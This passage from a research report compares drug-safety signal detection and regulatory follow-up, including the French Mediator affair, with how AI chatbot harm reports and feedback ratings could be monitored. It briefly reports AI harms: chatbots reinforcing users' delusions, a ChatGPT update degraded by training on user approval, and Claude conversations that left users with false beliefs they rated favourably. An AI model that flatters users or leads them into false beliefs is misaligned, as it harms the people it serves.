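*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compared ADHD drugs with one another, and methylphenidate supplied 51.3% of the reports. A sensitivity analysis that used methylphenidate alone as the comparison amplified the signals for the other drugs 4.8-fold. Methylphenidate had no strong signal even when compared with all reports on children, so its good result was not due to masking, in which heavily reported drugs or events skew the comparison and hide a signal. The study cites earlier evidence that important masking is uncommon in large databases and chiefly affects rarely reported events. This evidence is less reassuring for AI, because a new public database would start small and one or two chatbots might account for most of its reports.

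### False alarms and the people who check them

The thresholds also produce many false alarms. Jia, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, examined 1,384 American reports on a drug that lowers high blood potassium. They required each reaction to pass both the PRR and ROR thresholds, and 41 did. The two strongest signals were abnormal blood potassium, with an ROR of 180, and raised blood potassium, with 99. People take this drug because their potassium is too high, so many of these reports presumably describe the illness or a treatment that did not work well enough. Death also passed, with 520 reports, but Jia and colleagues point out that the patients often have severe heart or kidney failure. Similarly, complaints about a chatbot for lonely or depressed people would often mention depression even if the chatbot made nobody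 worse.

Someone has to sort the real signals from the noise. Grundmark, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, studied how much work this involves for four drugs in the European Union's database. For the prostate cancer drug bicalutamide, people had reported 950 different reactions, and 95 passed a threshold of three reports with a lower confidence limit above 1. If a specialist needed half a day for each, which is only a guess, that one drug would take more than nine working weeks. Most such signals are noise, according to Grundmark and colleagues, such as flukes, reactions already on the label and symptoms of the disease. A few are easy to dismiss, but assessing most of them takes an expert on the drug and the disease.

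The number of reviewers therefore limits how low the threshold can be. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes the trade-off. Very low thresholds produce more signals than staff can handle, and reviewing the false ones takes time away from the real ones. Thresholds that are too high delay or prevent the discovery of a reaction. The choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice between PRR, ROR and the Bayesian measures.

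To save reviewers' time, European regulators raised the minimum from three reports to five. In the four-drug study, this cut the number of signals by between 14% and 36%, depending on the drug. It also removed between 33% and 70% of the signals experts judged worth a closer look, at least until more reports arrived. That is a large loss for a modest saving of time. For a drug that few people use, the fourth and fifth reports may take a long time to arrive.

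Narrowing the comparison group worked better. When Grundmark and colleagues compared a diabetes drug only with other diabetes drugs, symptoms of diabetes no longer stood out, because patients on all the drugs had them. Across the four drugs, this removed up to 63% of the false signals that came from the disease, while detection of known reactions stayed about the same or improved. But the group can be too narrow. When they compared metformin only with drugs of its own chemical class, they detected none of its known reactions.

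The European Medicines Agency suggests other ways to use reviewers' time well. Staff can screen first for a list of medically important events and use stricter thresholds for older products, because a smaller share of their signals turns out to be real. The agency also recommends that each organization test its thresholds on its own database, because results from one database do not transfer reliably to another. Current methods still generate a substantial proportion of false alerts, according to *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026).

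### How long a signal takes

Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*, used FDA reports from 2002 to 2009 to calculate the PRR, ROR and IC for six pairs of drug and reaction every three months after the drug's launch. Three of the reactions were listed on the drug's label from the start, and these took 2 to 10 months to produce a signal. The three that were not listed took 19 to 44 months according to the study's summary, though its detailed results start at 18.

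| Drug and reaction | On the label at launch | Months from launch to signal | Months from launch to first FDA advisory | Reports before the quarter of that advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aripiprazole, malignant syndrome | Yes | 2–7 | | |
| Teriparatide, high blood calcium | Yes | 5–9 | | |
| Rosuvastatin, muscle breakdown | Yes | 5–10 | | |
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | No | 18–23 | 21 | 6 of 28 |
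| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | No | 19–24 | 20 | 2 of 123 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | No | 33–44 | 30 | 44 of 328 |

Judging by the last two columns, the statistics seem to have rarely given the first warning. For varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, the database held two reports of suicidal behaviour before the quarter in which the FDA issued its advisory, one short of the usual minimum. The other 121 came in that quarter or later. For exenatide, a diabetes drug, all three measures produced a signal only after the advisory. The antibiotic telithromycin was the only drug for which one measure, the ROR, crossed its threshold in the quarter before the FDA's warning. Hashiguchi and colleagues attribute the late surges in reports to publicity.

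So the 18 to 44 months are not a fair measure of how fast the method finds something new, because in some of these cases it mostly detected that the public had heard the news. Kefala and colleagues similarly argue that tests of detection methods should use only data from before regulators confirmed a reaction, since later data show how well a method confirms reactions that are already known. They built a dataset of the dates on which reactions entered European drug labels so that researchers can exclude the later data. About a quarter of the entries (25.5%) date from after the drug went on sale.

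Reports on unknown reactions also arrived later. Before the advisories, the median time from the start of the reaction to the report was 173 to 328 days, depending on the drug, compared with 99 to 126 days for known reactions. After the advisories, the median for unknown reactions fell to between 16 and 87 days. Hashiguchi and colleagues then recalculated the signals as if every late report had arrived 15 days after the reaction began. The signal for exenatide then appeared at five months or less, instead of 33 months or more. This probably overstates the gain, because people might never have sent many of those late reports without the publicity. The sample also included only six reactions, all of which had received wide media coverage.

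### A test that runs as reports arrive

If an analyst repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new report, a false alarm becomes more and more likely, because each test is another chance for one. Sequential tests account for this repetition. Vaccine monitors already use them, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to individual complaints about a single system, such as a loan-approval algorithm, to find groups of people whom the system harms more than others.

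The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. Call the share of reports μ and the share of users μ₀. The analyst chooses a factor β and tests two hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: μ < βμ₀
- Alternative: μ > βμ₀

When β is 1.75, a group that makes up 10% of users is flagged once there is strong enough evidence that the group sends more than 17.5% of the reports.

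A group may send more reports because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. If 1,000 people suffer harm and 60 reports come in, ρ is 0.06. Unfounded reports count too, so the ratio can exceed 1. The group has its own ratio, ρ_G. The analyst has to assume that it is at most b times the overall ratio, so ρ_G ≤ bρ. (This b has nothing to do with the b in the two-by-two table.)

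The proof takes three steps. The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. Since a rate of harm equals a rate of reporting divided by the report-to-incidence ratio,

relative risk = (group's reporting rate / overall reporting rate) × (ρ / ρ_G)

By Bayes' rule, the first factor equals μ/μ₀. A group with 10% of the users and 20% of the reports, for example, sends twice as many reports per person as the average. If μ is at least βμ₀, this factor is at least β. The second factor is at least 1/b, by the assumption about reporting. Therefore

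relative risk ≥ β / b

If no group's ratio is more than 25% above the average, b is 1.25. A flag at β = 1.75 then means the group suffers the harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed harm. If people in the harmed group rarely recognize what happened to them, ρ_G is low and the inequality still holds, but the group may never send enough reports to trigger a flag.

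Dai and colleagues tried three versions of the test, and the one that did best overall works like a bet against the null hypothesis. If a group has 10% of the users and β is 2, the null hypothesis is that the group sends at most 20% of the reports. The analyst starts with one imaginary dollar. With a betting fraction of 0.4, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. If the group sends exactly 20% of the reports, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches ten dollars is at most one in ten. If the group sends 40%, the money reaches ten dollars after roughly 40 reports. The real test adjusts the betting fraction as reports arrive. It also sets a higher target when there are more groups, so that the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group stays at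 most 10%. With 29 groups, the target is 290 dollars.

The first trial used real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination in the United States in 2021. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The fastest version needed 34 reports for the men, but its protection against false alarms is only approximate. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

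This trial had the benefit of hindsight, because Dai and colleagues searched only for myocarditis, assuming that doctors' published cases would already have drawn attention to it. They also had to estimate how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine, by multiplying separate figures for age and for sex. The test only compares groups with each other, so it would also flag young men if they got myocarditis more often than other people, with or without a vaccine.

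The second trial used simulated reports and data on 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large American lenders in 2019, split into 115 groups by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Dai and colleagues invented three patterns of complaint and simulated each 100 times. These are the average numbers of reports the betting test needed before its first flag.

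| β | Financially healthy applicants complain most | Everyone refused complains | Financially weak applicants complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

The alarm came soonest when most complaints were unfounded (right-hand column). Even so, in every setting, the groups the betting test flagged had suffered the harm at least 1.65 times as often as average. The fastest version was less reliable. In one setting it raised its first flag after 271 reports on average, but the groups it picked had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

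Nobody running such a system would know b, and the β they need depends heavily on it. In the simulation, when healthy applicants complained most, the largest group ratio was 1.4 times the overall one. To be sure of a relative risk of at least 1.2, the analyst would need a β of 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68, which the table suggests would take between 4,000 and 16,000 reports. When weak applicants complained most, the largest ratio was 2.7 times the overall one, and the necessary β would be 3.24, far above anything in the trial. The good results in the right-hand column therefore depend more on the data than on the proof's guarantee. Few AI products are likely to attract thousands of usable complaints about a single harm, so an analyst would have to settle for a low β and treat the flag as a reason to look further.

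### What the methods need and AI reports often lack

All these calculations add up reports over months, and frequent updates to AI products interfere with this. Suppose that model A went through six versions while its 12 delusion reports came in, and each version received two. No single version reaches three reports. Pooling the versions gives enough, but if only one had the fault, complaints from thousands of harmless conversations with the other five may dilute the signal. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem. The European Medicines Agency notes that most routine screening assumes a constant link between drug and reaction, and suggests watching for sudden jumps in reports to catch problems such as a faulty batch. But jumps also follow publicity and rapid growth in use, which are both common with new AI products.

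The calculations also depend on how harms are coded. Someone has to decide that "it told me I was chosen" and "it agreed that my neighbours were spying on me" belong in the same cell of the table. European regulators treat two medical terms as synonyms if a person reporting on a single patient could not reasonably be expected to know which one to pick. AI reports are less uniform. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), detecting some kinds of harm depends entirely on the people affected, whose accounts range from bug reports to police reports and news stories. A language model could code such accounts, but if it coded complaints about one product differently from those about another, the difference in coding would show up as a signal.

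A comparison group may be the hardest thing to find. The European method assumes that the other reports cover a wide variety of products, most of which don't cause the harm in question. A chatbot company sees mainly complaints about its own models, and those models tend to resemble each other. A public database could cover several companies, but its raw counts would depend on how often harm occurs, how many people use each product and how readily they report it, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) points out. The PRR corrects for the number of users, provided that people complain about other things at similar rates on every product. The test by Dai and colleagues requires knowing what share of users belongs to each group, which usually only the company can find out.

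Even with a good database, a harm that all products cause equally will not stand out. The European screening often missed reactions such as headache and nausea because they occur with many drugs. If every chatbot reinforced delusions at the same rate, each would have a PRR of about 1. A company could still notice the problem by dividing delusion reports by the number of conversations, but it would have to decide what rate was too high.

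## What happened after drug regulators detected a signal

After a signal passes a statistical threshold, someone with power over the drug still has to act on it. Regulators look fairly responsive in studies that follow a set of signals forward and count how many led to a decision, but slow in studies that start with withdrawn drugs and measure how long withdrawal took after the first warning.

### Following signals forward

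The FDA receives more than two million adverse event reports a year, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds less than a third of FDA regulatory actions are backed* (2022), but its published lists contain a median of only 48 potential signals a year. Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, traced all 603 signals listed from 2008 to 2019. The FDA had resolved 413 (68.5%) by December 2021.

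| Outcome | Signals | Share of the 413 resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Any regulatory action | 322 | 78.0% |
| Change to the drug's label | 319 | 77.2% |
| Safety communication or other public notice | 59 | 14.3% |
| No action | 91 | 22.0% |

Some signals led to both a label change and a public notice. Of the 322 actions, 319 included a label change, so a signal usually led to new wording for doctors and patients to read.

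The FDA had resolved 93.2% of the 399 signals that were at least three years old, leaving 27 open. These figures don't show whether a typical decision took three months or nearly three years. According to Fronteras Desk's *Study raises concerns about FDA evidence and transparency*, the law that requires the FDA to publish its signals sets no strict deadline for resolving them.

Dhodapkar and colleagues also checked whether outside evidence supported the FDA's decisions. The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, and the researchers found relevant publications on 57 of those 76. But 70% of the publications were case reports or case series, which describe individual patients and cannot show that a drug raises a risk. According to Schneider (2022), in *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*, a decision counted as corroborated only if a stronger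 study had found a significant link in the same direction. Seventeen signals met that test, or 30% of the 57 with publications and 22% of the 76 resolved.

The other decisions may still have been right. Nobody is likely to run a formal study of a very rare reaction, and the FDA can see full case details, companies' trial data and the decisions of foreign regulators. Joseph Ross, the senior author, told Schneider that the agency might have weighed other evidence but had not documented any. Since 2007 the law has also allowed the FDA to add a warning without proof, if there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. The paper also reports that about two thirds of the agency's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous reports.

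### The Sentinel System

The FDA can check signals using its Sentinel System, which searches health records and insurance claims with names removed, as *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* describes. These records include people who took a drug without being harmed, so they provide the denominator that spontaneous reports lack.

Dhodapkar and colleagues found relevant Sentinel assessments for only four of the 76 resolved signals, and none of the four corroborated the FDA's action. Four assessments are too few to conclude that Sentinel tends to contradict the agency. Sentinel also did not launch fully until 2016, after a pilot that began in 2009 (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025, *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*), so the signals from 2014 and 2015 came before the full launch.

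Regulators still rely mainly on individual reports to detect signals. Norén and colleagues, who include staff of the American, British and European regulators, cite a review in which only 2.9% of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019 rested on epidemiological data. Searching health records for new signals has produced little so far. In one pilot, researchers found about 500 statistical signals in the records of British family doctors, closed more than 400 at the first check and found no new adverse reactions among those they assessed in full. Three recent Sentinel searches, each on one drug, produced no new signals.

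### Which signals lead to action in Europe

European regulators act on signals at a broadly similar rate. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) started with 300 signals that the European Medicines Agency's safety committee assessed between September 2012 and May 2016. It analysed the 172 that had ended in either an update to the product information or no action, and 101 of these (59%) had led to an update. Most of the other 128 had moved into separate regulatory procedures, so the share of all 300 that led to action may be quite different.

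Signals with disproportionate reporting were no more likely to lead to an update (56%) than signals without it (60%), even though a high reporting ratio is often what raises a signal. The committee saw only signals that had passed earlier checks, so the ratio may already have helped select them.

The committee was more likely to order an update if the harm was serious, the drug was no more than five years old or at least three types of source supported the signal. A plausible explanation of how the drug could cause the harm roughly quadrupled the odds of an update, and the lack of one could lead the committee to reject a signal. When reports linked adalimumab and infliximab to brain tumours, one argument against the signal was that the molecules of both drugs are probably too large to enter the brain.

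### Working back from withdrawals

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson searched the literature for the first report of the adverse reaction that led to each drug's withdrawal. They measured the time from that report to the drug's first withdrawal in any country.

| Median number of years | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
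|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 | 4 |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 | 3 |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 | 10 |

In a quarter of cases, at least 15 years passed between the first report and the first withdrawal. Patients in other countries often waited longer, because companies or regulators withdrew only 43 of the products worldwide.

The shorter delays for newer drugs may be partly an artefact of how the study selected drugs. A drug launched in 1995 could be included only if it was withdrawn from at least one market within about 20 years, while a drug launched in 1955 had nearly 60 years. Even among drugs launched after 1960, the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently shrink. First reports came sooner after launch in later decades, but a quicker first report did not lead to a quicker withdrawal.

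Reported deaths did not reliably speed up drug withdrawals. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs for which death was a documented reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn from at least one market within a year of the first reported death, but 38 (47%) were not withdrawn anywhere for more than two years. This delay did not shorten over 60 years. Sixteen of the 95 drugs remained on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them.

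### Why the two approaches give different impressions

The response to the same drug can look like a success in one study and a failure in another. Suppose doctors publish the first case of liver failure from a drug in 2004. The FDA lists a signal in 2009 and adds a warning in 2010, and the maker withdraws the drug in 2014. Researchers who follow FDA signals would record an action within about a year, while those who start from withdrawals would record a ten-year delay after the first published case.

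The choice of drugs also matters. The FDA's list contains only suspicions that its staff already considered worth evaluating, so it makes the agency look better by leaving out any warning that they missed or dismissed earlier. Studies of withdrawals include only drugs whose harms were bad enough to end sales, and with hindsight the first report on such a drug looks like an obvious warning. They leave out drugs whose first reports were just as worrying but turned out to be false alarms, as well as harmful drugs that nobody ever withdrew.

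A warning can also circulate inside an agency for years without becoming a formal signal. The French government's inquiry into the drug Mediator showed how that happens, which neither approach would show.

### Mediator in France

The French company Servier sold benfluorex under the name Mediator from 1976. It was approved as an aid to dieting for people with high blood fats, or with diabetes and excess weight. The body turns benfluorex into norfenfluramine, an appetite suppressant. The body also makes norfenfluramine from two slimming drugs that Servier sold, Pondéral and Isoméride. At the recommended doses, all three drugs produced about the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood.

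In 1995 an international study linked the slimming drugs to pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and deadly disease that raises blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. By 1997 researchers had also linked the drugs to damaged heart valves, and France suspended both drugs that September. Mediator stayed on sale for another 12 years, and toward the end about 300,000 French patients took it each year.

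The government inquiry reconstructed what happened from 40 years of files and about 100 interviews (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011, *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR*). These are some of the warnings it found.

| Date | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1995 | Study linking appetite suppressants to lung hypertension | French medicines agency | It restricted the slimming drugs but not Mediator |
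| 1997–1998 | At least three alerts about misuse of Mediator | French medicines agency | It did not pass them to the drug safety committees |
| From September 1998 | Italian reports on the toxicity of norfenfluramine | European drug safety working group | Discussions stalled |
| February 1999 | A case of heart valve disease | Regional centre in Marseille, then the national database | Agency staff rated the link doubtful without requesting the doctor's file |
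| June 1999 | Staff note citing the valve case and a new case of lung hypertension | The agency's director of evaluation | The inquiry found no reply |
| October 2003 | A Spanish case of heart valve disease | European Medicines Agency | Servier gave up Mediator in Spain and Italy but not in France |
| March 2007 | Request to reassess benefits and risks | The commission that advised on drug licences | It did not propose withdrawal |

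In 1995 the agency restricted every drug licensed as an appetite suppressant, but not Mediator (benfluorex), because it was licensed for a different use. That same year, the health ministry banned pharmacists from using benfluorex in medicines they mixed themselves, on the grounds that it was an appetite suppressant. Nobody in the agency's evaluation department noticed that benfluorex was still on sale as a licensed product.

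Servier had encouraged this confusion. The Paris appeal court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2023) found that the company had knowingly concealed Mediator's effect on appetite from the drug's launch until sales ended. According to the excerpts of the judgment in Prescrire International's *Mediator° disaster* (2024), reports of lung hypertension had mentioned Mediator since 1989, but those patients had taken other drugs too, and each time the assessors mainly blamed Isoméride. European regulators act far more often when they know of a plausible mechanism, and Servier had obscured this one.

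The case of June 1999 was harder to explain away, because the patient had taken no drug other than Mediator. The national drug safety commission dealt with Mediator that July under "any other business", and its papers didn't mention the valve case. A technical committee held 17 meetings in the ten years from 1995, but in that time the drug's potential danger never reached the commission's formal agenda.

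The government later defended the agency in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. It said that an official investigation begun in 1998 could not identify the risk of lung hypertension because there were so few cases. Two serious cases would indeed be fewer than the usual minimum of three reports. Bensadon and colleagues nevertheless concluded that France should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999, and the appeal court later agreed. Their conclusion seems right even allowing for hindsight, because the agency had already suspended two drugs that put the same substance into patients' blood.

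Over the following decade, the agency repeatedly requested or waited for more studies. In 2001 Servier proposed a trial that would include heart scans, but the inquiry found no sign that the company had carried it out. In January 2006 France's national audit court criticised the agency for saying nothing while Mediator, which had left the Spanish market, stayed on sale in France, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'étrange confusion de l'ancien directeur de l'Afssaps* recounts. The agency's director replied, incorrectly, that the drug was no longer being sold.

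In July 2007 the agency changed Mediator's label, removing high blood fats from the approved uses and keeping diabetes, but it did not notify doctors. The share of prescriptions outside the approved uses then rose from about 20% to about 70%, presumably partly because prescriptions for blood fats were now among them. In a count of regulatory actions like that of Dhodapkar and colleagues, this label change would have been a success.

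### What finally forced a decision

Much of the decisive evidence came from outside the reporting system. Irène Frachon, a doctor in Brest, and her colleagues searched their hospital's files for patients with a leaking mitral heart valve. In *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010), they compared 27 patients whose leak had no known cause with 54 similar patients whose leak had a known cause. Nineteen of the 27 had taken Mediator, compared with three of the 54, and those three had started it only after their diagnosis. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and use of Isoméride, the odds of having taken Mediator were 17 times as high among patients with unexplained leaks (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83). The interval is wide because the study was small. It needed only 81 patients from one hospital, so someone could probably have done a similar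 study years earlier.

A trial that Servier submitted to support Mediator also found evidence of harm. The drug nearly tripled the odds of a valve leak compared with another diabetes drug, according to *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex*, although most leaks were mild and none caused symptoms. In July 2009 the drug safety commission still wanted to wait for further studies, one of which would take at least another year. In September it judged the risk unacceptable. In October the national health insurer sent the agency an analysis that also strongly suggested severe harm, and the agency suspended Mediator from 30 November. Bensadon and colleagues note that even in 2009 the number of serious case reports would not have been enough on its own.

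*Rapport sur la pharmacovigilance et gouvernance de la chaîne du médicament* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011) gives estimates of 500 to 2,000 deaths attributable to Mediator. The appeal court fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2 million and ordered them to repay about €416 million to health insurers. Servier called the decision disappointing and said it would appeal to France's highest court, ThePrint reported.

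The inquiry held Servier largely responsible, but it also criticised the agency. Officials were overworked and feared lawsuits from drug companies. The commissions looked for scientific consensus, so they treated every new study as a reason to postpone a decision. Their members saw withdrawal as a last resort and an admission of an earlier mistake. Some of the experts advising the agency had financial ties to companies. In practice, when there was doubt, the agency favoured the drug over the patient. Bensadon and colleagues warned against generalising hastily from one drug, and a case with so much concealment is unlikely to be typical.

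### What makes a signal hard to drop

The French agency could lose track of warnings about Mediator because nobody had to answer them. Several features of American and European drug regulation now make this harder.

The FDA must publish a list of potential signals every quarter, so outsiders can see which ones remain unresolved years later. This allowed Dhodapkar and colleagues to count them. The European Medicines Agency also publishes the signals its safety committee discusses, and records them in a tracking system that regulators share. However, the public would still not see an unanswered staff note like the one from June 1999.

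In Europe, a designated committee member or a lead country, depending on how the drug was licensed, is also responsible for deciding whether to confirm each signal, according to *Signal management and risk minimization strategy*. The committee then sets a timetable for assessing confirmed signals. Each assessment ends with a recommendation, which can be no action for now, a request for more information or a regulatory measure such as a label change. These rules would have prevented the agency from leaving Mediator off the agenda for ten years. They might not have prevented the delays after 2005, since the French commission could also have justified those as requests for more information. A deadline for the additional studies, with the drug suspended by default if the company missed it, would address those delays more directly.

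Regulators can also impose a decision on a company, but that power helps only if they use it. The French agency could have stopped sales of Mediator throughout the affair but did not do so until 2009. No study has compared similar agencies with and without these rules, so it is uncertain how much each rule helps.

### The case for caution

Many signals turn out not to justify any action. The FDA decided that no action was needed for 91 of its 413 resolved signals, and the European committee decided the same for 71 of the 172 that Insani and colleagues analysed. Acting on every signal immediately would have meant warning patients about risks that may not exist or, in the worst case, withdrawing useful drugs. Withdrawals can deprive patients of effective treatments and reduce public confidence in medicines, as Onakpoya and colleagues point out.

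Experts have disagreed for decades about the painkiller metamizole. The first recorded death was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. The risk may differ between countries, though researchers dispute that too. Onakpoya and colleagues found no well-established criteria for withdrawing a drug, and 83% of the withdrawals linked to deaths rested on case reports. Some later evidence did support the decision to act. In New Zealand, asthma deaths fell markedly after the asthma drug fenoterol left the market.

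Regulators should demand more evidence before withdrawing a drug when patients would lose more without it. In 1999 a French commission rated Mediator's medical benefit as insufficient, mainly because better alternatives existed, so withdrawing it on a false alarm would have done little harm. The same two cases would be a poor reason to withdraw the only treatment for a fatal disease, though they might justify a warning and an urgent study.

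Onakpoya and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate reported deaths faster and consider suspending a drug early. A regulator can lift a suspension if the alarm turns out to be false, but patients who need the drug go without it in the meantime.

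## What chatbot feedback buttons record and how companies use it

A user may press thumbs-down because they found a chatbot's answer dangerous, wrong, dull or too long, and the click looks the same in each case. A Yellow Card is more specific, because a doctor fills one in when they suspect that a drug has harmed a patient. Companies use feedback clicks mainly to compare versions of a model and to train new ones. Using clicks this way probably helped make ChatGPT worse in April 2025, and users' complaints then helped get the change reversed within days.

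### What a click sends

On Claude.ai, pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends the full text of the conversation to Anthropic anonymously, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. That text usually contains more detail than a drug regulator gets about a case. But if the feedback is anonymous, Anthropic presumably cannot ask the user what happened afterwards.

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback buttons in May 2023. A rating opened a text box, with tick boxes for whether the answer was helpful, honest and harmless. A year later, a thumbs-down brought up a list of categories instead. Users could not change a rating after sending it, so someone who liked a chatbot's advice and later found out it was wrong could not replace the thumbs-up with a thumbs-down.

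Microsoft advises designers to use such ratings to evaluate and train a system and to make decisions about deploying it. OpenAI has used them in all these ways. This can fix a fault. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers to help make GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than GPT-3.5. But none of these uses requires anyone to investigate an individual complaint or reply to it.

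Few users seem to get a reply to their feedback. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Of the 152 who had written comments, 17 (11.2%) had heard back from OpenAI, and nearly all 17 were satisfied with the response. Almost half of the 152 had no opinion on whether OpenAI had addressed what they raised. The survey is old, and many respondents were early adopters with a strong interest in AI, so ordinary users today may have a different experience.

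Most respondents also did not think of the button as a way to report harm. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked for feedback on harmful answers and ran a contest with prizes of $500 in credits. But of the listed reasons for writing a comment, respondents chose social or ethical concerns least often and contributing to AI development most often. Among 78 respondents who had never used the feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them (34.6%).

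### How often users give feedback

AI companies rarely publish how often people use these buttons. Anthropic has analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions from Claude, but its summary does not give their share of all conversations. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 episode gives no rate either. Meta has published one figure. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot receive a heart, which users add by holding a finger on the message. This figure does not cover complaints, which may be more or less common.

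Public collections of conversations give a better idea of how often people complain in words. One is WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations. *WildReward* (2026) checked 10,000 WildChat exchanges to see whether the user's next message commented on the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations in full and also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback.

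| What counts as feedback | Sample | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A heart on a message | Meta AI messages | About 0.1% |
| Praise in the next message | 10,000 WildChat exchanges | 1% |
| Explicit criticism in the next message | 10,000 WildChat exchanges | 17% |
| Any feedback, broadly defined, in the user's second message | 34 WildChat conversations | 88% |

The gap between 17% and 88% comes at least partly from different definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request to label a chart's axis as negative feedback, although it is hardly a complaint. None of these figures measures how much harm users report, because most of the criticism is about merely unhelpful answers.

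When people criticize an answer in the chat, their complaint goes to the chatbot and reaches a safety team only if the company searches for it. Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could find feedback in chats. The model found only 36% of the messages that human readers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Newer models would probably do better.

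Companies could also infer what users think of answers from their behaviour. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid volunteers as they read chatbot answers (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*). Software correctly predicted which answer a volunteer preferred 64% of the time with this data, compared with 55% from the text alone. This method would give companies many more ratings, but an answer that users prefer can still be harmful.

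Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Anthropic acknowledges that independent researchers must choose between company analyses, which often focus on the company's own questions, and public datasets, which overrepresent casual use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

### How users rate harmful conversations

People may give a harmful conversation a good rating because they enjoyed it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that users would come to believe something false, let Claude make their moral judgments, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations, and severe forms of the other two risks were rarer.

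They then examined over 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true across topics, so it's not just because people rate personal conversations higher than technical ones.

Ratings differed more when the conversation contained signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users regretted sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written received much lower ratings than average. But users who had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it gave above-average ratings. Some of them believed in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. A company that looked only at thumbs-down ratings would therefore find many of the regretted messages but miss most of the false beliefs.

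One weakness in the evidence is that a rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. Sharma and colleagues also could not test whether the same people would have preferred more cautious answers. The low ratings for regretted messages partly reflect the method, because the software often recognized this harm from users expressing regret. It would miss someone who regretted a message only a week later.

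Ratings are also a poor guide to whether a problem is growing. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose during the year, especially around June 2025. Claude may have become more harmful, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues also point out that if better models make fewer basic mistakes, users complain about those less, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback. Disproportionality analysis of drug reports has the same weakness.

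Good answers can also get bad ratings. *WildReward* found users who criticized a model for correctly refusing a sensitive request, and Liu and colleagues found users who praised a model for answering improper ones. However, refusals made up less than 3% of the answers that Liu and colleagues checked and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so they can explain only a small part of the negative feedback.

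### How thumbs-up data helped spoil a ChatGPT update

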